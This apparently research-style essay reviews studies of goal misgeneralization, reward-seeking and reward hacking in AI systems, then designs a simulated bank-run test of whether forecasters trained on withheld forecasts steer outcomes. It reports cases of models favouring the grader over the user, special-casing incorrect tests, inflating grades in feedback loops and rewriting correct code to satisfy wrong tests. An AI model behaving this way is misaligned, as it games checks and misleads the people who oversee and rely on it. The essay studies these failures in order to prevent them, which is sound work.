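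To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right rather than towards the wall. The network's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different wrong goal. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference.

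Agents did much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. This is encouraging for withholding, because a live question with a withheld forecast works like one of those levels, in that it separates goals that settled questions can't separate.

Results from a second game were less encouraging. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Nobody knows whether forecasting resembles this game or the first one.

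In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. A predictor might come to value a calm market in the same way, since calm markets are easier to forecast.

An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so a decent success rate does not show that an agent has learned to seek the coin. In a repeat of the first experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59 percent of test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent.

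In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other settings. One of their agents got rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it was competent, it usually cut down all the trees and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where the minimum regrowth rate was zero, the trees never grew back once they were all gone.

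This example is the closest of the set to forecasting because the agent itself changed the world it had learned in. A forecasting service that becomes popular might do the same. Its early forecasts don't affect outcomes, so its early training contains no evidence of what happens when everybody believes its forecasts.

Another agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own rewards. The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was given a prompt with ten worked examples, each containing two unknown numbers to ask the user about. When the user then requested the value of 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's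 6?"

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The failures also occur only when a new situation differs from training in a way the system can respond to, such as a coin that has been moved. Random withholding is meant to remove that difference, because released questions look just like withheld ones. The results therefore count most against predictors trained only on history and withholding schemes that exempt some questions or eventually stop.

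### What a model picks up from its training text

A model can also acquire a disposition without rewards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch, varying only the AI-related content of the training text. Each model's training text contained about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI. The last two got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

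Tice and colleagues then asked each model, acting as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 imagined situations. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The extra training text included documents matching some of the questions, and the researchers held the rest back to see whether any effect carried over to questions without matching documents.

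| Training text | Bad choices on questions the extra documents covered | Bad choices on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the bad stories had a small effect that didn't. All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. After this training, when prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on the bad stories did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for later training to target.

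In the first stage of training, these models were predictors trained on labels they could not affect. People or other machines had already written the text, so the models' predictions could not change it, and the training loss was a proper score. The models still ended up with very different inclinations. A model at this stage probably isn't pursuing anything and is only predicting what an AI assistant would do, given what it has read. That offers little reassurance if a company then uses it as an AI assistant.

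The experiment does not show that the models would distort a forecast. They chose between two described actions, and nobody checked whether the stories changed any probability they gave. It would be easy to repeat the study with stories about AI forecasters who make statements to push market prices up or down, and then ask the models for forecasts.

### Whether models work for the grader

Earlier parts of the argument for withholding relied on what a reward-seeker, a system that tries to score well and cares about little else, would do. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, have measured how far real models behave like this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model late in its training. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in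 the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

A model may not treat claims in a prompt as true, so Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs by training it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

1. They choose a harmless feature of computer code, such as writing a loop in a compact form called a list comprehension.
2. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and some other authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers ordinary loops.
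3. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies write programs, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap in the grader's favour is 60 percentage points. With only one copy, a rise in comprehensions would not necessarily show that the model favours the grader. The model might have inferred that users like them too, or the documents might have mentioned them a lot.

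Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while the gap between two other authorities stayed fairly flat and close to zero. They also tested honesty with a task the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The model from late in the run was much more likely than the early one to let its honesty depend on what it thought the grader rewarded.

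To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers tried it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. Mantic built its forecaster on gpt-oss-120b, so at least one real forecasting system leaned towards the grader, at least on one coding habit, before it had trained on any forecasts.

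A reward-seeking forecaster isn't necessarily dangerous, because under random withholding it gets the best score by being honest. But its honesty depends on its belief about which forecasts count, and an article announcing that the company now pays attention only to customer satisfaction could change that belief without changing any label. Højmark and colleagues say that even with a perfect grader, such a model could go wrong where nobody is grading or where grades no longer matter to it. Their o3 run rewarded many kinds of task. A run that rewarded only forecasts might produce a smaller gap, but nobody has measured it.

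### Reward hacking after training on honest answers

If released questions look exactly like training questions, a failure can't be explained by a difference between them, such as a misplaced coin. One experiment still produced a failure. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with one incorrect test among the correct ones. The model could pass the incorrect test only by writing a special case for that input. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting credit without doing the task properly.

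The researchers first told the model to pass the tests at any cost, and it hacked 28 percent of the time. They collected ten attempts at each problem under that instruction, used another language model to throw out hacks, and then inspected the remaining answers by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 honest answers. They then trained the model on those answers without the instruction to pass at any cost.

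On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more after training than before. When Azarbal and colleagues instead trained it on the same answers with the instruction left in, it hacked less.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the answers. The model mentioned the tests in about half of it and stated an intention to pass them in a third. In one case, the model considered writing a workaround for the incorrect test, then decided to solve the problem correctly. Training reinforced this thinking about tests along with the honest final answer.

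Results on other models largely support this. Training on the same 146 answers also made the larger GPT-4o hack more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less afterwards. Every model still hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

Many current forecasters write out their reasoning before they give a number. Suppose a forecaster reasons that announcing 90 percent would start a bank run, considers doing it, and then gives its honest estimate of 40 percent. The answer doesn't affect the outcome used to score it, and it scores well, so training reinforces all of it, including the reasoning about starting a bank run. This concern applies most directly to forecasters that learn by copying another model's reasoning, as Turtel and colleagues' did at first.

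The result from Azarbal and colleagues applies less to a forecaster that keeps training on its own withheld forecasts. They trained on a fixed set of answers, so when the model began to hack, nothing in training penalised it. A forecaster that began to distort its forecasts would lose points whenever the operators withheld one. A commenter asked whether the hacking would survive further ordinary training that kept filtering out hacks, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't test training on the answers without the reasoning, which another commenter guessed would remove most of the effect.

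Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. It can also be useful. In a later post, Azarbal describes a reversed version of the method, in which the model answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour and then trains on those answers under more permissive instructions.

### Feedback while the model is in use

All the experiments above involve some learning before the test. But a model can also adapt to feedback within a single conversation, without a training update. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it is harmful.

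Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite college application essays. A second copy graded each draft and suggested improvements, and the first copy revised the essay, five times in all. The grades rose well above those from human readers who used the same marking guide, and the human grades had started to fall by the last draft. A third copy, which saw only the essays, gave grades close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not just from using an AI as the judge. The gap was statistically significant only when the writer and the judge could see the same number of earlier drafts.

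GPT-4 showed less of the effect, but newer results don't suggest that it disappears as models improve. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models several attempts at a programming problem and showed them one failed test after each attempt. On 184 problems, they swapped the expected answers of two tests, so some of the feedback was wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both leading models in 2025, became less accurate over the attempts, often by changing a correct program to satisfy a wrong test.

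Chen and colleagues also trained two smaller models on this kind of task. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the program passed. Both the hidden tests and the feedback the models saw during training were correct, but training still made the models much more prone to follow wrong feedback later.

| Model | Hacking errors before training | After training | After training that included wrong feedback |
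|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

This repeats the CoinRun result in a language model. Following the feedback had always worked in training, so the reward couldn't distinguish a model that learned to satisfy the feedback from one that learned to write correct programs. Chen and colleagues used the same fix, adding examples in which the feedback was wrong and the reward still depended on the correct hidden tests. Errors fell sharply, though one of the models also became slightly worse on a separate set of problems.

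Most of the errors came not from crude cheating but from a model taking the incorrect test as a sign that it had misread the problem, and then solving a different one. A forecaster could similarly predict that a share price will fall, see it fall an hour later because people believed the forecast, take this as confirmation, and make a stronger forecast. Withholding some forecasts from readers controls what the training updates reward, but doesn't prevent this loop during use. Operators can break the loop by having the predictor answer each question without seeing its earlier forecasts or the market's response to them. Many would be reluctant to do this, because a forecaster needs recent news, which includes the effects of its own forecasts.

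### The closest thing to a direct test

The experiments so far support the claim that faultless labels don't determine what a system learns. They don't show that a forecaster trained only on outcomes it could not affect will try to influence outcomes. Testing that would require training such a forecaster and observing its behavior.

According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), earlier research on performative prediction, the machine-learning term for predictions that change what they predict, has mostly dealt with how well such predictors perform and whether repeated retraining converges. Armstrong and O'Rorke did train a network only on forecasts that nobody saw, but it was far too simple to choose a forecast for its effects. Krueger and colleagues' population-based training experiments produced models that steered outcomes, but they varied the training method and not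 whether anybody saw the predictions.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* plainly states the optimistic view that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting after deployment as if its answer had no effect on the label. That could well be true, but it is a claim about what the trained system does, so a diagram of the training process can't establish it.

The closest experiment is a small simulation in Hudson's work on scoring rules. A decision maker has eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A neural network predicts what each action would lead to, and the decision maker tends to choose the action with the best predicted results. Hudson trained the network with updates that took account of how its predictions changed that choice. As expected, the network learned to manipulate the decision maker, steering it towards actions with predictable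 results. This made its predictions for the chosen actions very accurate, but its predictions across all eight actions got worse overall.

Hudson then tried to train the manipulation out. One method removed the part of the update that ran through the decision maker's choice, which Hudson compares to training only on historical data. Another method made two predictions from the same network compete, so that one's gain was the other's loss. Both methods reduced the manipulation, but the competition reduced it faster and by more, perhaps because it led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions.

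Removing the reward for steering helped a predictor that already steered, but less than one might hope. I wouldn't read much into the shortfall, because in this simulation the predictions still influenced which action the decision maker took, and so which outcomes the network learned from. If the network wrongly predicted that an action would turn out badly, the decision maker would seldom take that action, leaving little data to correct the error. Properly withholding the forecasts would prevent this, because they couldn't affect which action was taken.

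### What a direct test would look like

A good test needs a setting where forecasts affect outcomes and more than one forecast can come true. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) offers a possible template, simulating groups of people who decide whether to cooperate after seeing predictions of what everybody will do. Under fairly mild conditions, a prediction that nobody will cooperate is always self-fulfilling. In some groups, no self-fulfilling prediction leads to the best result for everyone, so a predictor can't be both accurate and as helpful as possible.

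An experiment on forecasting could use a simulated town with many banks, where depositors read a forecast of the chance of a run and then decide whether to withdraw their money. Some banks could follow the reaction curve from the newspaper example. On that curve, the chance of a run matches the forecast when depositors read 10, 60 or 90 percent, and it is 40 percent if nobody sees a forecast.

Two predictors would start as copies of the same language model, with perhaps 8 billion parameters. A network trained from nothing would be cheaper, but it might behave well only because it has no idea that forecasts can cause bank runs. Each predictor would train on 100,000 questions. One would learn only from withheld forecasts and the other only from released ones. Because the learning rule matters, the researchers would train some copies with ordinary supervised updates and others with rewards,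 and do 20 runs of each combination, or 80 in total. For a bank with the curve above, they should expect roughly these forecasts:

| Training | Supervised updates | Rewards for a good Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| On withheld forecasts | 40% | 40% |
| On released forecasts | 10% or 90%, depending on the starting point | About 3% or 100%, depending on the starting point |

The extreme forecasts in the last cell are inaccurate but score better than accurate ones. Forecasting a run at 100 percent makes it 94.6 percent likely and gives an expected Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 90 percent.

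If the results match the table, the training works as the theory predicts. The researchers then stop training and change the situation, which is the more interesting part.

The researchers tell each predictor that depositors will read its forecast, then ask about possible runs at 2,000 banks. For each bank, the probability of a run has two fixed points, 20 and 80 percent, meaning that either forecast would be accurate once depositors had read it. A predictor that ignores its effect on depositors gives the probability of a run if nobody reads the forecast, say 50 percent. One that accounts for this effect has to choose between the fixed points, and accuracy doesn't favor either because they have the same expected score. If it chooses the higher chance of a run for 1,100 of the banks, that is about 4.5 standard errors from an even split. Half the questions should ask whether the bank will survive,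 to rule out a general tendency to give high numbers. Another 2,000 banks could have fixed points at 20 and 95 percent. Hubinger and colleagues would expect a predictor that optimizes its score to choose 95, because the outcome is then almost certain.

Each predictor answers 10,000 questions twice, once with a note that nobody will see the answer and once with a note that the newspaper will print it. Half the questions are about banks and half are about rainfall, which depositors can't change. Any shift in the rainfall forecasts shows how much the note itself affects the answers. If the shifts vary by about 5 points from question to question, the test could detect a difference of 0.2 points between the average shifts for bank and rainfall questions.

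If a predictor changes its forecast when the newspaper will print it, that alone wouldn't prove steering. When only one forecast can come true after being printed, a predictor that switches to it may just be accounting for how readers will react. Switching to a forecast that is wrong once printed would be much more suspicious. The researchers should also ask each predictor what would happen if the newspaper announced 90 percent. If a predictor can't answer, its not steering doesn't show that it is honest, because it might steer if it knew how.

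Højmark and colleagues' method could test why the predictor trained on withheld forecasts was honest. One copy of the predictor could receive documents saying that the company scores only unread forecasts, and another could receive documents saying that it scores printed ones. If the two copies then make different forecasts for the same banks, the predictor was honest in order to score well.

**Rare questions with high stakes.** Suppose one training question in 10,000 is about a giant bank whose failure would bring down the whole town, and the predictor sees only about ten of these in training. After training, the researchers ask it 3,000 such questions. If it never distorts a forecast, they can be about 95 percent confident that it distorts fewer than one in a thousand forecasts on questions of this kind.

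The predictors might not misbehave in this test unless deliberately trained to, and the researchers would then learn little about whether withholding forecasts can remove such behaviour. They should therefore also plant some. They could train a few copies to exaggerate the risk by 50 points for giant banks only, then repeat the training on withheld forecasts with giant banks making up one question in 100, in 1,000 or in 10,000. Ten runs at each rate would give a rough idea of how rare a distortion has to be to survive. This estimate would be useful even though a planted habit might be easier or harder to remove than one that developed naturally.

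In a simulation, unlike in real forecasting, the researchers know the true chance of every event. They can compare each forecast with it, so even slight shading is easy to find. If honest errors are around 5 points, 100 forecasts are enough to show that a predictor shades its forecasts about a particular group of banks by one point.

The main weakness would be the number of runs. If none of 20 withheld-trained predictors steers, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs with no steering, which is affordable for small models but very expensive for large ones. A capable model might also recognise the town as a simulation and behave accordingly. Companies that already sell forecasts could do part of this test without a simulated town, by asking their own predictor each of next week's questions with and without the note about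 publication and checking whether its forecasts change.
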